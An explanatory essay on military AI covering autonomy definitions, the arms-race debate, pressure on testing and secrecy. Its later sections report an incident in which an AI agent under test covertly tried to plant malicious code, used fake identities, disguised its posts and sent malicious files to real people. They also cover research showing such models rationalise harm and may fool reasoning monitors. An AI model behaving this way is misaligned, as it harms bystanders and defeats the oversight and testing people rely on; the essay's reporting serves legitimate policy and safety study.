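# Military AI: the risks of secret development, of putting AI in drones and missiles, and of use against an enemy

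## What is military AI, and how does it differ from civilian AI?

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that sorts intelligence reports to software that steers a missile onto its target. Much of it is routine work in logistics, personnel and training. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre expected armed forces to use AI as widely as they use computers or electricity. He did not find this worrying in itself, but he was concerned about particular uses, including weapons that choose their own targets and anything to do with nuclear arms.

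Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then led the Pentagon team that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. He reviewed that policy's successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He is now vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and has written two books on the subject, *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds*. He has argued that states are not in a traditional arms race over AI, but that competition between them is still dangerous.

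Automation in weapons is much older than today's AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Lauren Kahn trace its history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). They start with a light-chasing "electric dog" from 1916, whose inventor promised that it would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. By the 1980s the United States had the Patriot missile-defence system and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. Both can detect and shoot at incoming threats faster than any person. Since then, weapons have begun to use a different kind of software, which can carry out more of an attack.

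### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden behind the enemy's front line. It has to find the launcher, identify it, track it, decide whether to strike, carry out the strike, and assess the damage. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain, and AI can help with every step.

Finding the launcher means searching more hours of drone video than analysts can watch, so image-recognition software goes through the footage and flags objects of interest. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to do this, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The software scores the categories an object might belong to, say 91 per cent rocket launcher and 6 per cent lorry, and an analyst may check the result against other evidence such as intercepted radio traffic.

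When a launcher drives off under trees and reappears on a different sensor, software can link the sightings so that a commander sees one moving target instead of several separate ones. Ukraine's Delta system combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors with reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

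At the decision stage, software can rank the launcher against other targets and suggest a weapon. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been used at this stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites news reports that Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, was used inside Maven during the American war with Iran in early 2026. According to those reports, the automated targeting process allowed a pace of strikes that human staff alone could not have sustained.

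If a drone carries out the strike, enemy jamming may cut its radio link in the last kilometre. Some Ukrainian weapons can then continue without the link and hit a target from a stored library of permitted ones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), an interview with Horowitz. Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon in this last part of its flight. Afterwards, software can compare pictures from before and after the strike to assess whether the launcher needs a second strike.

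Armies can automate all of this gradually. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared this to the way cars acquired cruise control, then lane-keeping, then automatic braking and self-parking. Each addition is small, but together they move towards a car without a steering wheel.

### Who picks the target

For most arguments about military AI, the number of automated steps matters less than which step a person keeps.

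A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. Horowitz and Kahn place such software between the decision to start a military operation and the use of a particular weapon. They insist it is not a weapon system, because people decide what to do with its recommendations.

Other software is built into the weapon but leaves the choice of target to a person. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Under its *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current form of the policy that Scharre's team drafted, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track, identify and prioritize potential targets, time its own shot and home in on the target. An operator must still have selected the individual target or the specific group of targets. In the example, an officer selects this launcher and the missile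 carries out the remaining steps.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A missile would be autonomous, for example, if an officer sent it to circle a wood and destroy any launcher it recognised.

A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch and stop attacks, and a human out of the loop can do neither. The same weapon can move between these categories. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Phalanx gun's operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can handle. The gun then picks its own targets, with the crew on the loop. Horowitz also imagines a future air-to-air missile that would switch on its seeker after launch, use image recognition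 to look for an aircraft, and attack it. A person would decide to fire the missile, but people would be out of the loop after that because they couldn't call it back.

### Software that learns from examples

Older automated weapons run on explicit rules, such as treating any object that approaches faster than a set speed and on a set course as a missile. These rules can be wrong, and weapons built on them have killed people by mistake, but an engineer can trace afterwards which rule produced which action. Modern systems, by contrast, are "trained, not programmed", as Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it.

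An image classifier is the simplest case. Its developers collect many thousands of pictures and label each one as a launcher, lorry, tank or bus. A neural network, which is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, turns the brightness and colour of each dot in a picture into a score for each label. The scores are meaningless at first. After each batch of pictures, a training program changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the scores more accurate, and it repeats this until the classifier does well on new pictures. The developers don't specify that a launcher has tubes, so the classifier may rely on the tubes, the shadow, or a muddy track that happens to appear in most of the launcher photographs.

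Large language models are trained in a similar way, but on a far larger scale. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts billions of numbers or more to improve those predictions. Further training rewards useful answers and success at tasks. Unlike a classifier, the resulting model can summarise intelligence reports, write code or draft a plan of attack.

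In both cases, the finished file contains numbers, with no readable rule such as "fire only if". Researchers can work out part of what the numbers do, but far from all of it. Engineers therefore have to check the system by testing it on many inputs, and the results apply only to inputs like those tested. A difference between the training data and what the system meets in use, which engineers call distribution shift, can degrade its performance without warning. *Hands on the Trigger* gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which will do badly on pictures of Russia or Germany. Its wrong answers can look as confident as its right ones.

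Image-recognition models and language models mostly do different jobs. Horowitz and Kahn point out that software running on a weapon needs a narrow, well-bounded function, and they doubt that a language model would currently add enough there to justify the extra testing it would require. On their account, image-recognition models run on the drone, while language models, where armed forces use them, help headquarters staff.

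### Secrecy, weapons and an enemy

Hospitals and banks may use the same kinds of model as militaries, with the same weaknesses. Three features of the military setting change what those weaknesses can lead to.

The first difference is secrecy. When a company releases a civilian model, customers, rivals and academics start looking for faults the same day, and many publish what they find. A military system may be examined only by its developers and a few cleared testers. Oversight can also be hard to see from outside. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the special senior review that the policy had required for a decade. The difference is only partial, because armed forces take much of their AI from commercial companies. Outsiders may know the underlying model well but know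 nothing about the military data, settings and weapons used with it.

The second feature of military AI is its connection to weapons. Civilian AI can also kill, as accidents with self-driving cars have shown. But cars are designed to avoid hitting anyone, while weapons are designed to destroy, so a recognition error leads directly to an attack on the wrong thing. A missile strike also can't be reversed the way a bank payment can.

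Military AI also has to work against an enemy trying to defeat it. Banks face fraudsters and every company faces hackers, so this too is a difference of degree, but few civilian products have a state's whole armed forces working against them. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming, decoys and false signals among the causes of a weapon's failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. An enemy also makes realistic testing harder. Scharre noted in 2019 that Waymo's self-driving cars had driven over 10 million miles on public roads, in the conditions they would face in use. Armed forces have almost no comparable data, because they cannot test a system in wartime conditions before a war begins.

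These features do more damage in combination. Suppose that in most of an army's training photographs, enemy launchers sit under one pattern of camouflage net, and its classifier has learned to recognise the net instead of the launcher. The few testers with clearance use pictures from the same collection, so the classifier passes. The army installs it in 5,000 loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area looking for a target and destroy themselves when they hit it. The enemy recovers one that failed to explode, tests its camera on different objects, and discovers that the classifier identifies the net alone as a target. It then moves the nets from its launchers to delivery lorries in a town. Because the munitions all run the same classifier, they all make the same mistake at once, whereas 5,000 human crews would have made different mistakes and some would have noticed that something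 was wrong.

The example is invented, but US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised this worry in a letter of June 12, 2026 to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent enemies from manipulating its weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, notes that governments have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. US policy classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A ship's gun from 1980 qualifies when its crew switches it to automatic. No weapon of that period came close to meeting a 2011 British definition, which required a system to be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". The Air University article *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* criticises that definition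 as unrealistic. People who agree on every fact about existing weapons can therefore disagree about whether any of them are autonomous.

The American directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that "human" had been removed. The deletion changes little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

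Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can also depend on the phrase "specific target group". According to the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. So a missile is semi-autonomous when fired at a formation that an operator has selected, but autonomous when fired at any tank of that model. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the phrase unclear and wants it updated. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) had already objected that the distinction exempts any weapon its makers can class as semi-autonomous from the senior review, including weapons meant to kill people. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, adds that many existing weapons fit several categories, depending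 on the mode they are in.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often say it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz reports that his office deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He would drop the phrase for conventional weapons because it suggests constant supervision, which even an ordinary radar-guided missile does not get after launch. In his view, the judgement lies in the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to fire. That is a fair description of existing missiles, but it is less reassuring for a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time, since the person who launches it can judge only what they can foresee. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need much closer oversight, because it would meet far more varied situations than a missile in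 open sky.

The vocabulary of military AI became a subject of public dispute in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "fully autonomous weapons" or for mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those terms on February 27. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he had no problem with Anthropic's position but that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, and the phrase is not the Pentagon's term. A forum post, *AI Companies and the 99% Lethal Autonomous Weapons Myth* (2026), objected that a company can rule out full autonomy and still supply a system that is 99 per cent autonomous, which in practice may be no different.

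A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and Bondar and Mande want the update to cover more than the drone or missile. They argue that if software at headquarters selects the target, assigns the weapon and times the strike without an operator stepping in, that software is the autonomous weapon, whatever it commands. Horowitz and Kahn don't count decision-support systems as autonomous weapons because people still approve the targets. Both positions depend on whether the approval is real. The software supports the decision of an officer who examines each target before passing it on, but if the officer approves a long list unread, the software has in effect chosen the targets.

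## Is there an AI arms race, and does competition make military AI less safe?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Will Roper, then in charge of buying weapons for the US Air Force, warned in 2020 against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI did not fit the technical meaning of "arms race". He still thought the competition was dangerous, because it could push armed forces to use AI before testing it properly.

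### Why Scharre rejects the phrase

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. It requires at least two states whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The states must also be roughly equal in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace wrote that military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but that in an arms race it grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 to 25. If a state buys new technology to keep up with a rival but its total spending grows at the usual rate, it is only modernising. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, but most definitions include rapid growth.

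Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and strength, but they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Strictly, this doesn't test Wallace's definition, since it is a share of the budget and not a growth rate. But it shows that AI spending was too small to drive an arms race, because doubling it in a single year would have increased the whole budget by only about 0.7 per cent.

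He also objected that AI is not a weapon. He compared it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use in thousands of ways and which nobody can count the way they count battleships. States may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and he expected this to matter more for national power in the long run than any military use. His objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for armed drones, which are weapons that governments count.

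Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. He cited the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that reducing a rival's security isn't bad in itself and may even deter an attack. But the rival's response can leave both sides worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no great advantage to either. With AI, rivals might automate more and more decisions to match each other's speed, which could make a war harder to control. They might also rush systems into service with too little testing, which Scharre called a race to the bottom on safety.

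### What the 2026 and 2027 budgets show

Scharre held to his view in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. By then he estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and he said this was "not even a priority", despite what defence leaders claimed. He described a competition to adopt AI rather than an arms race. American companies might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thought the US armed forces were at least five years behind the companies, so the lead gave the military no advantage.

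The Pentagon then asked for much more money for drones. For the 2026 financial year, it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. For 2027, it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying troops under attack, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It requested another $21 billion for items including munitions, counter-drone technology and uncrewed jets. The categories don't match exactly between the two years, but the main figure quadrupled. The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

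Wallace's threshold applies to growth in a state's total military spending. The drone programmes taken alone exceed it many times over, but any small programme can quadruple. The extra $40 billion for drones would raise the current military budget by a little under 4 per cent, which is nearly a normal year's growth for the entire budget and far more than AI research could have added in 2020. The full request, a 42 per cent increase, would easily pass the threshold if Congress granted it.

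The drone figure also overstates the change. Much of the press coverage was about one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to about $54 billion. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new total combines all the department's uncrewed programmes for the first time, including training and maintenance. Most of this money is also not for AI. In the 2026 request, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, only $1.2 billion was for the software that makes drones autonomous, against $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft budget probably pays for some AI, but it also pays for many drones that a pilot steers by remote control.

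It is also uncertain how much Congress will provide. Puresource News reported that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The other $53 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, and the group would have up to five years to commit it. Spread evenly over five years, the total would be about $11 billion a year, which is less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation in October 2026. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already said that without the money he would cut "exquisite" weapons, meaning advanced and expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to *Pentagon may 'sacrifice'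 traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). That would be modernisation in Wallace's terms.

Rivalry with China over AI is only one of the motives. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, and also cites low munitions stocks and limited factory capacity. The committee called its recommendation the largest annual investment of its kind in US history, adjusted for inflation, but at 3.22 per cent of national output it is well below the Cold War average.

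Wallace's definition also requires a second state's spending to grow fast enough, and the evidence for China is poor. China publishes no figure for military AI or drones. Its announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold, and many foreign analysts believe the true total is higher. On the public figures, the United States and China are not in an arms race over AI in Wallace's sense. But Scharre's 2021 remark that spending was "nowhere near large enough" to be called an arms race no longer fits American plans for drones.

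Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame in 2026, argues that the United States, China and others are already racing to build AI-powered forces, and that this is adding to record military spending. He doesn't say how fast spending must grow to count as an arms race, and uses the term more loosely, for rivals arming in response to each other. There is a race in that sense, and Scharre would probably agree, since he compares the contest in speed to the way predators and prey evolve against each other.

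Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race because it could encourage other states to skip tests. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and some AI safety organisations already use the idea of a race with China to justify lower safety standards. As a counterexample, they cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and who, during the nuclear arms race, proposed limiting the danger from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. The parallel is loose because his limit was for power stations, not weapons, but it suggests that a country can compete hard and still decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

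### How haste gets past the testers

Armed forces have strong reasons to test their weapons. Commanders want equipment that works, and military versions of a product often have to survive harsher conditions than civilian ones. Scharre acknowledges this but thinks other pressures can outweigh these reasons.

Armed forces are used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020 accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members, and more than 5,000 people died in accidents unrelated to war. Commanders regard such deaths as tragic but part of preparing to fight. Nobody yet knows the accident rate of a new technology, so officials can't weigh it properly against the benefits. An organisation that badly wants a project to succeed may also persuade itself that the danger is smaller than it is, which some researchers believe happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in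 1986.

Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. If a rotor descends too fast, it can sink into its own turbulent air and suddenly lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. The programme planned 103 tests of this hazard but, under pressure to keep to the schedule, carried out 33, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The programme manager later admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. In April 2000 an Osprey entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 service members. It was one of four crashes during the aircraft's development, which killed 30 people in all.

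The Osprey case is good evidence that schedule pressure can lead to skipped tests and deaths. It is weaker evidence about international competition, because the deadline came from the budget process and no foreign rival was about to field a similar aircraft. It suggests that a programme can cut corners without a race, and that a race would add to existing pressures.

AI makes the problem harder because testers may not know which hazard to look for, whereas the Osprey's engineers knew the hazard and had a list of tests for it. If an image classifier has learned to recognise a camouflage net instead of a rocket launcher, testers will find out only if someone thinks of moving the net. Testers who are short of time will probably drop the unusual cases first, though these are the most likely to expose such a fault. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged in 2019 that the Pentagon's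 testing methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications" (quoted by Scharre).

In a race to the bottom, rivalry leads militaries to skip tests, and one likely reason is that each believes the other is skipping them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours he worried that China's armed forces might take more risks because they feel behind, or because an order from the top overrides doubts about a drone's failure rate. But he also said that the Chinese officers he had talked to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. Both are impressions rather than data on Chinese testing. American officials may still act on the worry, and Chinese officials may draw similar conclusions about the United States.

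### Pressure on testing since 2025

Hegseth argued for speed on January 9, 2026, in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It was the Pentagon's third strategy for speeding up AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He listed test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and rules on data sharing among the "blockers" to remove. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not written into law.

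Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing, and results from the previous model may not hold for the new one. The risk is small for a chatbot that drafts memos but larger for the strategy's "Agent Network" project, which is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution".

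The strategy still calls for testing, through constant field experiments with quick feedback from users, and these may uncover faults that a laboratory would miss. Whether such experiments can replace formal trials depends on what happens when a system fails. A bad summary of a report is easy to correct, but a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicles could do serious harm before a field experiment reveals the fault.

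President Trump's memorandum of June 5, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), is more balanced. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it calls for a national security test range if Congress funds it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum drops several layers of review that the Biden administration had required before deployment, and interprets it as assuming that safety work can be done during adoption instead of beforehand. The memorandum also says America's competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and that kind of belief can drive a race to the bottom.

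The clearest sign of pressure on testing is how the Pentagon has treated its operational test office, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military staff under one senior official, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would add to the office's work by having it ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", and would create a register of failures and near misses. The office could not do this extra work well with half the staff and a third of the money.

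These cuts to testing capacity show that senior officials treat testing as a source of delay and justify this by pointing to a race. They are not evidence that any particular AI weapon has entered service untested.

### Slow programmes can skip tests too

Many people inside and outside the Pentagon would say the real problem is that the military adopts AI too slowly. According to Annett and Giordano, Michael has argued that the department has historically used too little AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed version of this view. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and used autonomous drones as a case study to examine eight bottlenecks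 that slow the adoption of AI.

Steckler found that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data, and that drones need a lot of piloting. He blames entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a weakened industrial base, all of which he expects to persist unless the country faces an existential threat. A total war with a power such as China would remove most of these obstacles, but perhaps too late, because the United States would have to find substitutes for Chinese drone parts, build factories and retrain its forces while fighting.

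Scharre (2026) largely agrees in *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, produced only hundreds. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, while Ukraine makes four million a year. He also says the Navy turned a planned carrier-based combat drone into a flying fuel tanker, which in his view protected pilots' jobs but limited the carriers' reach. He welcomes the Barrier Removal Board and wants the Pentagon to adapt at wartime speed, but adds that "speed alone won't be enough" and that AI needs guardrails and proper testing.

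This is slightly at odds with his warnings in 2021, but he had answered the objection then. A weapons programme can move slowly through some stages of development while rushing others. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, called that decision "acquisition malpractice". A slow bureaucracy therefore does not ensure good testing. It may even make testing worse, because full trials tend to come late in a programme, when earlier delays have used up the time and money.

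Steckler also opposes cutting tests to help the Pentagon move faster. He recommends modernising them, with more money for test sites and for teams that try to make systems fail. He warns that deep cuts to testing capacity could endanger soldiers and slow adoption, since troops will make little use of a system they don't trust.

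## Why is military AI developed in secret, and does secrecy add to the danger?

If an army tests a weapon badly, other people who examine it later may still find its faults, but classification keeps most of them from seeing it. Armed forces accept this because some weapons work only while the enemy doesn't know about them, and because software is unusually easy to hide.

### Why armed forces hide their AI

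Suppose a navy trains software to detect enemy submarines from faint patterns in underwater sound. If the enemy finds out, it can make its submarines quieter or keep them closer to home, and the navy loses much of its advantage. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* calls military assets that depend on secrecy in this way "clandestine capabilities". Much military AI fits this description, including any image classifier that an enemy could fool by moving a camouflage net.

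But a weapon that nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, the same two political scientists later worked out when a state in a long peacetime rivalry is likely to reveal a capability. They expect it to do so more readily if it could duplicate the capability, so that exposure would not leave it with nothing, and if the rival may be unable to find a countermeasure.

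With military AI, there can be reasons for both disclosure and secrecy. Developers can retrain a classifier after the enemy learns about it, so exposure is less harmful than it would be for a unique sensor, but the enemy may be able to develop a countermeasure just as quickly and cheaply. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) recommends a compromise in which states show what a system does but hide how it works. An air force could, for example, show a group of drones finding targets without a radio link but keep the recognition method secret. According to Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, a state may also reveal a little about a system to mislead rivals into wasting money on defending against something they only half understand.

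A state can keep an AI capability secret for much longer than a new ship, because hardware is harder to hide. A warship spends years in a shipyard where satellites can photograph it, and a long-range missile has to fly before anyone can rely on it. Engineers can load new targeting software into a drone through a cable, and the drone looks the same afterwards. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes a similar comparison between warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels, and cyber weapons, which are neither large nor easy to tell from their civilian counterparts.

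A state may also keep its military AI secret to hide weakness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Bluffing should be easier with AI, because a video of a drone hitting a tank doesn't show whether software or a pilot was steering.

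### What classification takes away

When a researcher finds a fault in a public AI model, other people can repeat the experiment and try it on rival models to see whether the fault is general. To test a classified system, they first need a security clearance and a reason for access, and anything they find may stay inside the programme. Engineers on another secret project may then spend months rediscovering the same fault, or miss it. The register of failures in the Senate's draft defence bill would help prevent this inside the armed forces, though probably not outside them.

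Secrecy also weakens lawsuits, which often force companies to hand over internal documents. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the US government. The Air Force refused to release its accident report, arguing that this would harm national security, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). When the families obtained the report about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not deceived the judges. Courts have limited means of telling whether a secret protects soldiers or officials when they are asked not to look at the document that contains the evidence.

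Secrecy can also harm the armed forces themselves. Holmes notes that a weapon kept completely hidden may perform badly because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. This should matter especially for AI, because operators need experience to know when to distrust its output. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction", calls them a danger to its mission, and proposes using AI to manage secret information.

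### The test of Claude Mythos 5

A British test in July 2026 gives an idea of what publication can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks, according to its *Incident Report*. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out many steps without a person directing each one. The testers gave them real internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

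On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. It had created several fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

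Staff eventually counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs. AISI found no real-world harm but said the margin was narrow in several cases. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither worked for AISI or Anthropic.

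The test contributed to the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond its limits, and nobody had told it to avoid contacting real people. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the correct instructions. AISI could not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI published its report on August 4, a week after the alert. In October its researchers rebuilt the test with simulated people and questioned the model about what it was doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found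 similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, so readers could compare the two.

AISI belongs to a government department and had access that the public lacks, so it is not an outsider in the usual sense. It made a difference because it was independent of the developer and free to publish. A military tester could in principle be independent of the developer but not free to publish. Its results would then reach the developer and the Pentagon, but not the makers of other models with the same fault.

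This incident would have been less likely on a classified network. Such networks are normally cut off from the open internet, so an agent there could not have contacted a stranger's software project. But that protection depends on someone setting it up correctly. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which it told Claude that a test had no internet access when a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. An agent on a closed military network would also still have access to military users and their files.

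### A model as an insider threat

Scharre warned in 2026 that a deceptive AI model would be a new kind of insider threat. Security officers use this term for people who abuse their authorised access, such as an analyst who copies secret files. Armed forces guard against this abuse by checking backgrounds, limiting what each person can see, and requiring two people for the most dangerous tasks.

Testing is the nearest equivalent to a background check for an AI model, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one. A fault in a model may also reach further than one disloyal analyst could, because copies of the same model may be at work in hundreds of offices. The other precautions carry over better to AI. An agent that can read only the files it needs, and can't send anything out without a person's approval, can do limited damage whatever it has learned in training.

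The AISI findings give Scharre's warning some support. If a model answers that an action would hurt people and then takes that action, an officer can't rely on questioning the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that invalid justifications could make it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Anthropic (2026) describes a public case outside any test, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

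Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task AISI had set, by means that nobody had authorised. None of this is evidence of a model secretly working against its owners over a long period. The behaviour is closer to that of a recruit who breaks the law to please a commander. That is still dangerous in an army, particularly if the task is to find targets or get into an enemy's network, where deception is part of the job.

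### Who checks the classified versions

The Pentagon has begun using "military-tuned" frontier models, the most advanced commercial models adapted for its own use. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, after its dispute with the company. Further training can change how a model behaves, so published results for the civilian version may not hold for the military one.

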